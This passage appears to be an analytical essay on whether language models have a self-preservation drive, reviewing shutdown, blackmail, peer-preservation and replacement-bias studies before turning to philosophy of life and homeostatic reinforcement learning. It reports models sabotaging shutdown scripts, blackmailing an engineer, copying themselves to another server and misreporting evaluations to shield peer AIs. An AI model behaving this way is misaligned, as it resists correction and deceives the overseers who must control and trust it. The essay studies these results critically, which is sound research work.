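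Grok 4 interfered with shutdown in about 93% of trials when it had no instruction about it. The rate fell to 72% when the researchers put an instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message, but was 97% when they put it in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that are supposed to carry more authority. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* mentions only Grok 4's rise from 93% to 97%, which could give the impression that the instruction always increased interference.

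### Four explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for results like these. One is that the model is imitating text it was trained on. Another is that the model infers it can't finish its task once it is off, as Hinton and Bengio would expect. A third is that the model has two conflicting instructions and misjudges which one the user cares about more.

The fourth explanation is that developers have overtrained the model to complete tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, and it may strengthen the tendency to get past obstacles so much that the model does so even when it understands that it should stop. Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for Palisade, told ScienceAlert that a person announcing a shutdown "just reads like another obstacle".

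These explanations lead to different expectations when researchers change the test:

| Explanation | The task is finished or absent | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Shutdown becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | resistance can continue if the situation resembles a familiar story | depends on the character that the wording suggests | resistance rises, because people fear death more than sleep |
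| Derived goal | resistance stops, unless the model has another goal | resistance stops if the instruction outweighs the task | no change if an ordinary shutdown already ended the task |
| Confusion over instructions | resistance stops | resistance stops | no change |
| Over-trained task completion | resistance stops | resistance falls but may not stop | little change |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model. For example, a model could learn from human writing how to reason about means and ends, then use that reasoning to arrive at the goal of staying on. But imitation is the only one of the four explanations that gives us reason to expect a model to resist shutdown when it has no task left to finish.

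### Clearer instructions and finished tasks

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, made all three changes. The two Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own version of Palisade's environment. They counted the model as complying only if it went straight ahead with the step that would shut the machine down. Trying to submit its answers early, for instance, counted as a failure.

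By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no warning. It complied in 84% when the researchers had told it beforehand to allow any shutdown, and in 100% when they also made clear that this took priority over the mathematical problems. It complied every time under the original instructions, too, if the request came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these last two tests. (When something never happens in 1,000 runs, its true rate is probably below 0.3%, so these results leave room only for very rare resistance.)

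Gemini's written reasoning before it acted supports the confusion explanation. When Gemini had received no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of runs. Failures after a warning were fewer, but 89% of them included this question. In the comments beneath the post, one of the investigators compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may suspect that the announcement is itself a puzzle.

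Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried these instructions in their environment and found that they worked less well than their own wording. This could be further evidence of confusion, but it also fits over-trained task completion, since it might take a very firm instruction to override a strong habit. Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers think neither survival behaviour nor ambiguity can be the whole explanation.

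The two teams also got different results when they made the shutdown permanent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100%. The AI Accelerator Institute reports that Palisade found more resistance when models believed that shutdown meant permanent deletion. If Palisade is right, this is some evidence for imitation, because an ordinary shutdown stops a model from finishing its sums just as deletion does. Both results could hold if permanence matters only when the instructions leave the model room to choose.

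None of this rules out survival as a derived goal. A commenter on the post argued that a model might correctly predict that shutdown would stop its work but give priority to an explicit instruction. The investigators replied that they would worry much more about a goal that a model carried from one setting to another than about one it took from its instructions, because people can change the instructions. The commenter thought this distinction mattered less than it seemed, since a model could infer in each new task that survival was useful. Another commenter suggested training a model to have a goal and then checking whether it resisted shutdown to pursue it. That would be a better test of whether clear instructions can always override such a goal.

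### Blackmail without a goal

In his talk, Russell cited a blackmail test as proof that AI systems already have a self-preservation instinct. In the version Fortune (2025) describes, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The emails it read there showed that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The testers had also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

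In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study covering 16 models. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic stressed the problem was not unique to its own models. The scenario left a model only two real options, blackmail or replacement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that when only a harmful action can preserve a model's goal, the test may measure problem-solving rather than self-preservation. It also notes that some models reasoned about their value to the company rather than their own interests.

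Anthropic also ran a version of the experiment in which it gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities as they did. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from Anthropic that a commenter quoted beneath Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, and a few declared that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

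This result is hard to reconcile with the three explanations that depend on a task. It fits imitation well, since AIs that discover both a plan to replace them and a compromising secret are familiar from fiction. Even if the models still had a general goal of helping the company, as a defender of the derived-goal explanation could argue, they should have accepted a replacement that would help it equally well or better, unless they distrusted what they had read about the replacement.

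Later evidence suggests that the behaviour depends more on the prompt. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports a March 2026 Google DeepMind study that traced blackmail and similar behaviour largely to wording that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such wording, the risk fell to almost nothing. Anthropic's results from the version without a goal seem to conflict with this finding, although the companies may have tested different models in different scenarios.

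An earlier test by Apollo Research shows how strong such wording can be. Hinton told an audience in July 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine points out that Apollo's researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also shown it a company email saying it was being shut down because the firm no longer wanted to pursue that goal. Asked about this, Hinton said he had based his remarks on a paragraph in the *system card* for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on the model's training and testing. Apollo observed a derived goal, and a very explicit one. The test is good evidence that a model can work out that survival is useful, but no evidence that it wants to survive for any other reason.

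*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests models with a prompt that states they are in a simulation and offers two choices. The prompt then asks for both the "superficial" thoughts that users will see and the true inner thoughts that nobody will know. The scoring counts a survival choice in either set, so a model could score as having a self-preservation instinct when it is only portraying a convincing character with something to hide.

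### When survival costs the task

In shutdown tests, staying on helps the model finish its work, so it is hard to tell whether the model is protecting itself or the work. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts the two in conflict. Language models controlled agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy for each move and 1 for staying still, and gains 50 by reaching an energy source. It dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

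In one experiment, researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models complied in every trial. When the agents had to cross an area of poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

An agent that refuses to enter the poison can't get the treasure, so neither a survival goal derived from the task nor an excessive drive to complete it can explain the refusals. Imitation can explain them, because people avoid poison in life and in games. Masumori and Ikegami similarly suggest that human writing is full of survival-oriented reasoning, which models absorb as they learn to predict it. Yet three of the more capable models entered the poison every time, so for them an instruction outweighed whatever they had absorbed.

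The researchers also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half of them. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% but had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

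Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, presumably because an agent has less at stake in a game. But the extra sentence changed neither the rules nor the agent's chances, and it may have led GPT-4o to imitate a game player instead of a starving creature. Every rate in these two experiments is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. With so few trials, a change as large as that from five attacks in six to one in six, in either direction, would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

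Agents driven by GPT-4o-mini also reproduced without being told to, although doing so used 150 units of their energy. Because this left each parent closer to death, it wasn't self-preservation. It seems to reflect a general picture of how living things behave, which a model could easily learn from text about them.

### Protecting other models

Protecting another model isn't self-preservation, but it is useful evidence because the model's assigned task gives it no reason to do so. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models jobs such as evaluating another AI's work at a fictional company, which would shut the other AI down if they did the job properly. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, but all eight sometimes tried to, for instance by misreporting the other AI's performance. They did so more often for an AI that had cooperated with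 them in the past, and the highest rate was 99%.

The presence of a peer also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials with a peer present, compared with 1% without one. A goal of surviving to finish the task should have been about as strong in both cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally refused openly instead of acting in secret, and called shutting down its peer unethical.

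Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why models did this. The possibilities include role-playing, patterns in the training data, a genuine preference, and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. Song and her colleagues do not take the behaviour as a sign of sentience or friendship, according to *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026).

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five models, although some rates differed considerably from the originals. It also tested four models with the AI peer replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected people about as much as they protected other AIs, which counts against the idea that AI systems feel a special loyalty to their own kind. The result is consistent with models imitating people, who often cover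 for colleagues they like, and also with models applying an overly broad idea of harm.

The replicators then looked for when in training the peer-protecting behaviour appears, using OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers have published versions from several stages. The behaviour was already present after the model had learned from example answers, and later training changed its form more than its total amount. They couldn't test the model before that stage because it couldn't yet use tools. More reasoning made the behaviour more common in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

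### Judging one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a routine decision about a software upgrade, rather than the dramatic situations used in blackmail and shutdown tests. In each of its 1,000 generated cases, a candidate system scored up to five percentage points better than the system already in use. Each of 23 models judged every case twice, once as the existing system and once as the candidate.

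The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system, but recommended the upgrade when it played the proposed replacement. A model that always favoured upgrades or always favoured caution would score zero. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. When playing the existing system, models often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when playing the replacement.

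These models may have been arguing for the side they were given, as a lawyer would, without any concern for their own existence. Migliarini and colleagues checked this by asking models to judge the same cases as outsiders. Across all the cases, the candidate's recommendations usually agreed with the outsider's, so most of the inconsistency came from the existing system's resistance to replacement. But when the gap in scores was small, which is when the bias was worst, gpt-oss-20b, judging as an outsider, mostly favoured the existing system. In those cases, the candidate's bias towards itself caused at least part of the inconsistency. Arguing for an assigned side could produce both the existing system's bias and the candidate's.

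Changes in wording had large effects. One version of Qwen3-30B had a self-preservation rate of 77%, which fell to 32% when the researchers told it to accept replacement. In a second version, which reasons at length before answering, the rate fell from 33% to 3%. Describing the proposed replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system also lowered the rate, from 77% to 68% in the first version and from 33% to 17% in the second. However, the second version's baseline varied a good deal between runs.

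Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in identity. This would fit models imitating people, who might well object less to a successor who was in some sense still them. A more mundane explanation could be that a fine-tuned version of a system is usually easier to install than a completely different one, so a sensible adviser would worry less about the difficulty of switching.

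Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the lowest rate of self-preservation bias, at 3.5%. But when the researchers used real models and their published test scores, it agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. Its low rate may therefore reflect too much deference rather than good judgement.

### What newer models do

Anthropic has since tried to train its models not to blackmail people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the behaviour, which the company had found in the Claude 4 family. According to The Jerusalem Post, the new training material included documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow and stories in which AI systems behave admirably under pressure. Explaining the principles and giving examples worked better than giving examples alone. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted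 to blackmail in the company's tests.

Stories about good machines made Claude less likely to blackmail people, which is some evidence that it had learned to do so by imitating stories about wicked ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The results also come from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they concern a well-known test. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says passed that test perfectly, still refused to let its peers be shut down in Potter and colleagues' experiments.

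AI agents can misbehave seriously for reasons unrelated to survival. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program scoring their test worked.

### Why imitated fear proves little

To judge whether an animal feels pain, scientists often check whether it guards a wound, gives up food to avoid a shock, or seeks out a painkiller when injured. A crab that does these things can't have learned them by reading about pain, so pain is at least a reasonable explanation for its behaviour.

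A language model is trained on countless human descriptions of pain and fear, so it could produce all the usual written signs of them whether or not it felt anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the *gaming problem*. Training a model to predict human text is enough to make the usual tests for feelings unreliable, even if the model isn't trying to fool anyone.

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, the prompt asked each agent at every step to describe its "thoughts and feelings", so the agents could be expected to mention some. One agent told its victim that it was forced to attack because its energy was low, and added, "No hard feelings." People often say this to each other, and the model could have picked it up from them.

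The gaming problem also makes denials unreliable. Migliarini and colleagues point out that safety training can teach a model to say it has no wish to survive, even if it acts otherwise. So a model's claim that it isn't afraid of being switched off is about as uninformative as a claim that it is.

Resistance to shutdown is real even if the model is only imitating a character in a story, because the computer still stays on.

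### From language models to other machines

The experiments don't show a general tendency towards self-preservation in electronics, because spreadsheet programs run on the same kinds of chips as language models and don't resist being closed. A warehouse robot that had never learned from human writing could not acquire survival behaviour by imitating that writing, but it could still acquire some through design, evolution or reward.

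If Russell is right that models get their survival behaviour from human writing, the lack of an evolutionary past doesn't guarantee that a machine will lack the disposition. This matters for the evolution claim because Zador and LeCun's point was that AI systems never went through natural selection themselves. A defender of the claim could reply that natural selection is still the ultimate source, because it shaped the people who did the writing, and models trained on the words of people indifferent to death would presumably be indifferent too. But a defender who says this gives up most of the original argument by accepting that a disposition can pass from evolved brains into text and from text into a network running on silicon.

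If a language model had a standing drive to survive, the drive should show up with or without a task and should not depend much on how the prompt is worded. The models in these experiments don't meet that standard. A single sentence in the prompt can greatly change the results, and the same model can pass one test and fail another. But models have also resorted to blackmail without an assigned goal and protected their peers, which suggests that they are not only trying to finish their work.

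Behaviour alone may not settle the question, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Researchers could instead look for internal states that respond to threats. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post suggested looking for a pattern of network activity that corresponds to avoiding shutdown. If the same pattern appeared when a model faced deletion, replacement or a loss of power, and suppressing it stopped the resistance in every case, that would be strong evidence of a standing drive. Researchers obtained similar evidence in mice by altering the activity of a few cells, which changed how often the animals fled. *Peer preservation in LLMs* also calls for studies of internal mechanisms, since its experiments measured only how often the behaviour occurred.

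Even if a language model had a self-preservation drive, it would be protecting something quite different from what a rabbit protects. Marshall distinguishes staying on from staying alive, and a language model can be switched off and later run again exactly as before.

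## Whether self-preservation requires a body that must maintain itself

According to the living-organisation claim, a language model can't have self-preservation of its own, because switching it off does it no harm. A rabbit, by contrast, has something to lose because its body must keep working for it to exist. If it stopped breathing for ten minutes, it would die.

### Why a living thing has to keep going

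The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism lasts only through metabolism, taking in matter, building some of it into its body and getting rid of what it has used. Jonas saw this as a kind of freedom, because the organism doesn't depend on any particular matter, but it also constantly needs new matter.

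Jonas used the point against early researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, who thought that a torpedo steering towards a ship had a purpose. He answered that such a machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only as long as it is running. Hitting the ship matters to the navy that fired the torpedo, but it can't matter in the same way to the torpedo, because it meets no need of the torpedo's own.

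Having to keep going isn't enough, though. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it takes in fuel and oxygen, and nobody thinks it is trying to stay alight. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a property that cells have and flames lack, which is that a cell makes the parts that produce it. Its enzymes build a membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can go on building. A flame melts its own wax but doesn't make its wick. Maturana and Varela called the cell's organisation *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making.

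Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of autopoiesis, or self-production, in 1974. On a grid, a catalyst joins pairs of small particles into links, and the links bond into a chain that closes around the catalyst. Small particles can pass through the chain, but links and the catalyst can't. Links occasionally break down, and new links from inside the chain fill the gaps. In 1997, Barry McMullin and Varela found that the published rules left out one that the original program had used to prevent loose links from bonding with one another. Without that rule, loose links tended to bond until few were free to make repairs.

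Maturana and Varela denied that living things have purposes. They thought an observer reads purpose into what is only a self-producing network. Varela later changed his mind and argued, with Andreas Weber, that such a network has purposes of its own. The philosopher Barrett asks whether their argument shows that living things really have purposes or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why they seem to. Barrett thinks later work has left this unresolved.

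In later work, Di Paolo (2005) pointed out that autopoiesis alone doesn't make anything better or worse by degrees. Suppose a cell can survive between 10 and 40 degrees. At 39 degrees and rising, it is just as intact as it was at 25, so if only being intact counts, nothing has gone wrong yet. Di Paolo added the requirement of *adaptivity*, which means that the system must detect that it is approaching a limit and act to avoid reaching it. For a cell that does this, 39 degrees and rising is worse than 25, because its own regulation works to counter it.

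According to Quanta Magazine, Di Paolo also pointed out that the two halves of autopoiesis conflict. A cell must be open to its surroundings to take in the matter and energy it needs to build itself, but it must also close itself off to stay distinct from them. It manages this by adjusting what its membrane lets through according to its needs at the time. If it stopped making these adjustments, it would fall apart, a condition Di Paolo calls *precariousness*.

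### The argument that a program has nothing to lose

These ideas support an argument against self-preservation in today's AI:

1. Something can be good or bad for a system only if the system's existence depends on what it does.
2. A program's existence does not depend on what it does.
3. So nothing is good or bad for a program.
4. A system has self-preservation of its own only if its survival is good for it.
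5. So a program cannot have self-preservation of its own.

This argument is consistent with machines that brake, recharge or disable a shutdown script. It implies that they do not do so for their own sake, whether their programs were designed, trained or evolved.

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that AI "agents" aren't really agents, for three reasons. First, organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm's target comes from someone outside it. Second, an organism's signal processing can't be separated from its body, but engineers deliberately isolate software from hardware. Third, organisms live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are badly defined and the organism has to work out what is relevant. An algorithm deals with problems that someone has already defined.

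Jaeger's first reason is the most relevant here, and it is a good one if "setting a goal" means having a goal that comes from one's own needs. But a program could still protect itself as a means to a goal a user gave it, and Jaeger's account doesn't rule that out.

Marshall applies the argument directly to the shutdown tests. In his article, as Digi24 reports it, a rabbit's staying alive is the continued activity of breathing, digesting and repairing itself, not a result of that activity. Interfering with the shutdown script let the language models continue their task, but it didn't start any process that kept them in working order. The people and equipment around the models maintained them. Marshall adds that being off differs from being dead because death is irreversible. He notes that even Harari, who thinks AI agents can acquire a will to survive, has admitted that it isn't clear what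 death would mean for an AI.

Some animals can shut down and start again, which blurs the contrast between off and dead. In 2021 Russian researchers reported reviving rotifers, tiny freshwater animals, after about 24,000 years in Siberian permafrost. A frozen rotifer doesn't eat, breathe or repair anything. It survives, as a stored file does, because its structure stays intact. Yet nobody concludes that rotifers have no stake in living. Marshall's argument is therefore stronger when it rests on self-maintenance, because a thawed rotifer has to feed and repair itself again, and a language model never does.

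### Batteries, bills and replacement

A program's existence can depend on what it does, so the premise that it doesn't is false if taken literally. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because people who liked its manner had complained. What the model had written to them helped bring it back. More generally, companies keep running models that earn money and retire those that don't.

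A defender can reply that this sort of dependence doesn't give a thing any stake in the outcome. A café might keep an old jukebox because customers enjoy its songs. The jukebox survives because of what it does, but it would be odd to say that being popular is good *for* the jukebox. The reply correctly shows that depending on one's own activity isn't sufficient for having a stake, but the argument didn't claim that it was.

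It also means that the argument needs a stronger version of the premise about programs, namely that a program's activity doesn't produce or repair the program. That version is true of language models. According to Quanta Magazine, it would be false if a model's output had to create and maintain the model's own structure, so that saying the wrong words would damage it. During reinforcement learning, a model's output does affect its structure, because developers adjust the network according to how good the output was. But if the model produced nothing, the network would stay as it was.

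To keep the argument valid, though, a defender must strengthen the premise about good and bad in the same way, so that something can be good or bad for a system only if the system produces and repairs itself. This is less obvious than the original premise. A newborn baby can't feed or warm itself, and it survives largely because it cries and other people choose to respond. The crying still plainly serves the baby's own good. The defender has to say that it matters only because the baby also has a metabolism that milk and warmth keep going. That may be right, but it needs its own argument. The contrast with the jukebox doesn't provide one, because a jukebox also lacks sensors, needs and any way to respond to danger.

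A flat battery is a weak example of a stake for the robot's body because most robots, like Grey Walter's tortoises, work again after a recharge. It is a better example for a program running on the robot, which loses whatever it has learned since it last saved its work. A computer's main memory stores data as small electric charges that leak away, so the memory circuits typically have to read and rewrite every charge at least once every 64 milliseconds. The data is therefore precarious and lasts only through constant activity, but the memory circuits refresh the charges whatever the program is doing, so the program doesn't maintain itself.

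An AI agent that had to pay for its own server could come closer to having a body it must maintain. Such an agent might earn $12 a day from odd jobs online and pay $10 a day to rent its computer. If its earnings stayed below $10 for long, the computer's owner would shut it down. If the agent noticed its savings falling and looked for better-paid work, it would be acting before it reached a limit, as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. But it still wouldn't make or repair the machine it ran on, whereas a hermit crab, which doesn't make its shell, does make the rest of its body.

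### Which self a language model would be preserving

When a rabbit dies, its body, memories and temperament all end. With a language model, one of these can end while the others continue, so it isn't obvious what the "self" in self-preservation refers to.

| What might count as the self | What ends it | How the model's output could affect whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The stored file | someone deletes every copy | people may keep or retire a model depending on how useful it is |
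| One running copy | someone stops it, or the power fails | the model may be able to run commands that prevent a shutdown |
| One conversation | the user leaves or deletes it | a dull answer may end it |
| The character the model plays | further training changes it | developers may train away answers they dislike |

The models that interfered with Palisade's shutdown script were keeping one running copy going, and nothing in the test threatened the stored file. In Apollo Research's test, the model that copied itself to another server was preserving the file. A model could do either without the other. A model that acts only to preserve its file shouldn't resist when a running copy is stopped. A promise to keep a backup shouldn't change the behavior of a model that acts only to keep a copy running.

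Replacing a model with a newer one ends its work but needn't destroy its stored file. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Researchers could test which self, if any, a model protects by telling it, in different trials, that its file is safe, that another copy will continue the conversation, or that its character will pass to its successor. If the model resisted less in only one of these cases, that would indicate what it had been protecting. Migliarini and colleagues' finding that models resist a fine-tuned successor somewhat less is a first step, though it has other explanations.

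Having copies doesn't by itself remove the stake in surviving. People with an identical twin are as afraid of falling off a cliff as anyone else. But twins have lived separate lives since before birth. Two copies of a language model given the same conversation, with randomness switched off, will normally give the same reply, so it is hard to say what is lost if one of them stops.

### A patient on a ventilator

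Intensive care poses a difficulty for the premise that a system needs a stake before anything can be good or bad for it. A ventilator can breathe for a patient while a tube delivers food and a dialysis machine cleans the blood. For a time, the patient does not need to take any action to stay alive, but the self-preservation instincts remain. Patients on ventilators often gag on the breathing tube and sometimes pull it out, which can kill them. Similarly, a pet rabbit whose owner provides for all its needs still bolts when a shadow passes over its hutch.

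Defenders of the living-organisation claim can reasonably reply that the machines supply oxygen and food, but the patient's cells still have to use them to rebuild their tissues. "What it does" must therefore include metabolism as well as behaviour. On this reading, the patient still has a stake in survival, and so does the baby.

If an animal's stake in surviving lies in the metabolism of its cells, that stake can stay the same while its protective behaviour changes completely. Deep anaesthesia stops a patient from gagging without ending metabolism. In the mouse experiments, researchers turned escape on and off by changing how certain neurons fired, while the mouse's need to stay alive remained the same. So a stake in surviving doesn't explain when an animal will protect itself, and we can't conclude that a machine without one won't protect itself. The stake might explain why protecting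 itself is good for the animal.

On Jonas's view, a bacterium that swims away from a poison has a stake in escaping, whether or not it feels anything. Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, treats autopoietic life as the necessary physical sign of conscious experience. She imagines that limited resources force a choice between an AI that begs not to be unplugged and a silent premature baby, and concludes that the AI is at best a functional mimic. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, also ties consciousness to life. Even if they are right, a functional mimic could still keep itself running.

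Nautilus' *Can AI “Feel” Pain?* describes a recent preprint by Cameron Berg and colleagues, who looked for something that works like a bad state in systems without a body. They found patterns of activity for pain in 25 language models from five families, distinct from the patterns for fear, sadness and negativity in general. The pain patterns appeared when someone harmed the AI but not when someone harmed the user. When the researchers added these patterns to a model's activity, its output expressed discomfort and worthlessness. One model, Qwen 2.5, pressed a "pain relief" button even when this made it do worse at its task or harmed the user.

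The experiment is stronger evidence than a model's statements about itself, because the researchers changed an internal state and saw the behaviour change. But the preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, the psychologist Gary Marcus is sceptical of it, and Berg says it doesn't settle whether the models feel anything. The models could have learned both these patterns and how people in pain behave from human descriptions of pain.

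Unlike an animal that ignores pain, the model also comes to no harm if it ignores the state. Pain normally warns of damage, so people born unable to feel it tend to injure themselves badly, often without noticing. The models' pattern doesn't seem to warn of anything that would damage the model. A defender of the premise can therefore call the state bad only in the sense that the model avoids it. That sense may be enough to predict what the model will do, but avoiding the state still isn't self-preservation, since a system that acted only to escape an unpleasant state might not resist being switched off.

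### Whether AI is already alive

Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that today's AI is alive. A former Harvard Medical School professor and founder of several biotechnology companies, he defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment, and thinks AI systems have all four. His definition doesn't require carbon, cells or a nervous system. If he is right, the claim that self-preservation requires living organisation might not exclude today's AI.

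He compares AI to a virus. The genetic material of a virus, made by a chemist from ordinary chemicals, does nothing by itself. Inside a cell, it directs the cell's machinery to make copies, some with errors, and the copies that replicate best spread. He answers the objection that AI depends on human hardware and electricity by arguing that all life depends on its surroundings, as viruses depend on cells and people depend on an atmosphere and a food chain.

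That answers a weaker objection than the one Jonas and Di Paolo make. Their objection is that AI doesn't build or maintain itself, not that it depends on its surroundings, since metabolism is also a form of dependence. A person turns some of their food into muscle and skin, whereas a model contributes nothing when technicians replace failed parts in a data centre. The virus is a good comparison, because a virus also relies on something else, the host cell, to build its parts. But a virus particle doesn't flee, hide or conserve its energy. If AI is alive only in the way a virus is, calling it alive gives no reason to expect it to protect itself.

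Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria, the chief executive of the Spanish company Sherpa.ai, also thinks that life doesn't depend on what it is made of, but he defines it differently. In an interview in Infobae's *Por qué la inteligencia artificial está redefiniendo lo que entendemos por vida* (2026), he says a living system must have intelligence (an ability to predict), autonomy, and a tendency to preserve its own existence. He says the early voice assistants Siri and Alexa had only intelligence. He thinks some current systems are beginning to show self-preservation, because they try to avoid being switched off and ask for more resources, so we may be seeing the first stages of a non-organic form of life.

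Uribe-Etxebarria's definition of life requires self-preservation, whereas Haseltine's does not. Uribe-Etxebarria therefore can't use his definition to show that AI has self-preservation, because he would have to establish that before calling AI alive. His evidence is the same sort of shutdown behaviour that Marshall attributes to an unfinished task. He supports a broad definition with a remark by the chemist Robert Shapiro, who asked how we would define a mammal if the only one we had ever seen were a zebra. That is a good reason not to include carbon in the definition of life, but it is an equally good reason to be careful about including self-preservation, which we also know mainly from life on Earth.

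### Machines with needs

Engineers can test the living-organisation claim by building machines with conditions they must maintain. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt in 1948 with the *homeostat*, a machine of four connected units. Each unit had a pivoting magnet that moved a needle, and the needle's position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. The needles represented what Ashby called essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that an animal must keep within limits to survive.

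When a needle on Ashby's homeostat went too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 randomly chosen settings, which changed how the unit responded to the rest. The four units had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings between them, and the switches kept moving until they reached one that brought all the needles back and held them there. If Ashby reversed a connection, so that a current that had pushed a needle towards the centre now pushed it away, the homeostat became unstable and then found a new combination that worked. Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed.

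The homeostat kept its needles within limits that had no bearing on its own survival. A needle could have stayed at the edge for a week without harming the machine. Ashby had chosen the limits, and the machine would have kept to different ones just as well.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed between 2011 and 2014, connects needs like these with learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides how much reward each event brings. Keramati and Gutkin instead calculate the reward from the learner's internal state. They first measure how far that state is from its ideal, which they call the drive, *D*. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

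reward = D(before) − D(after)

A simplified robot with one need shows how this works. Let *b* be its battery charge as a percentage, and let

D(b) = (100 − b)² / 100

At 40% charge, the need is 60²/100 = 36. At 70%, it is 30²/100 = 9, and at 100% it is zero. Charging from 40% to 70% gives a reward of 27, while charging from 70% to 100% gives only 9, although both add the same amount of energy. The reward for charging is larger when the robot's battery is low, much as food is worth more to a hungry animal.

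The rule also prevents the robot from gaining reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery. If it got a point for every percentage point it charged, it could gain unlimited reward this way. Under this rule, the robot loses 36 points when its battery runs down from 100% to 40%. Recharging one step later wins back 36, but if a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, that is worth only 32.4, so the robot has a net loss of 3.6. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that a learner that maximises this kind of reward, with later rewards counting for less, also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the ideal over time.

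If the robot has a second need, it has to weigh one against the other. Suppose that charging by 30 percentage points also heats the battery to 10 degrees above its ideal temperature, and that the need to cool down is the square of the excess, divided by 10, which makes 10. A robot at 40% will still charge, because charging reduces its need for energy by 27 and raises its need to cool down by 10. At 70%, charging would reduce its need for energy by only 9, so the robot will wait until its charge is lower, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to wait.

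This is much more like a standing drive than a reflex, because the same few needs can guide many kinds of behaviour. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues used the method to train simulated agents in two environments (*Emergence of Integrated Behaviors through Direct Optimization for Homeostasis*, 2024). The agents learned to behave differently depending on their internal state. Of the reward definitions the researchers compared, the one based on the change in need gave the best results.

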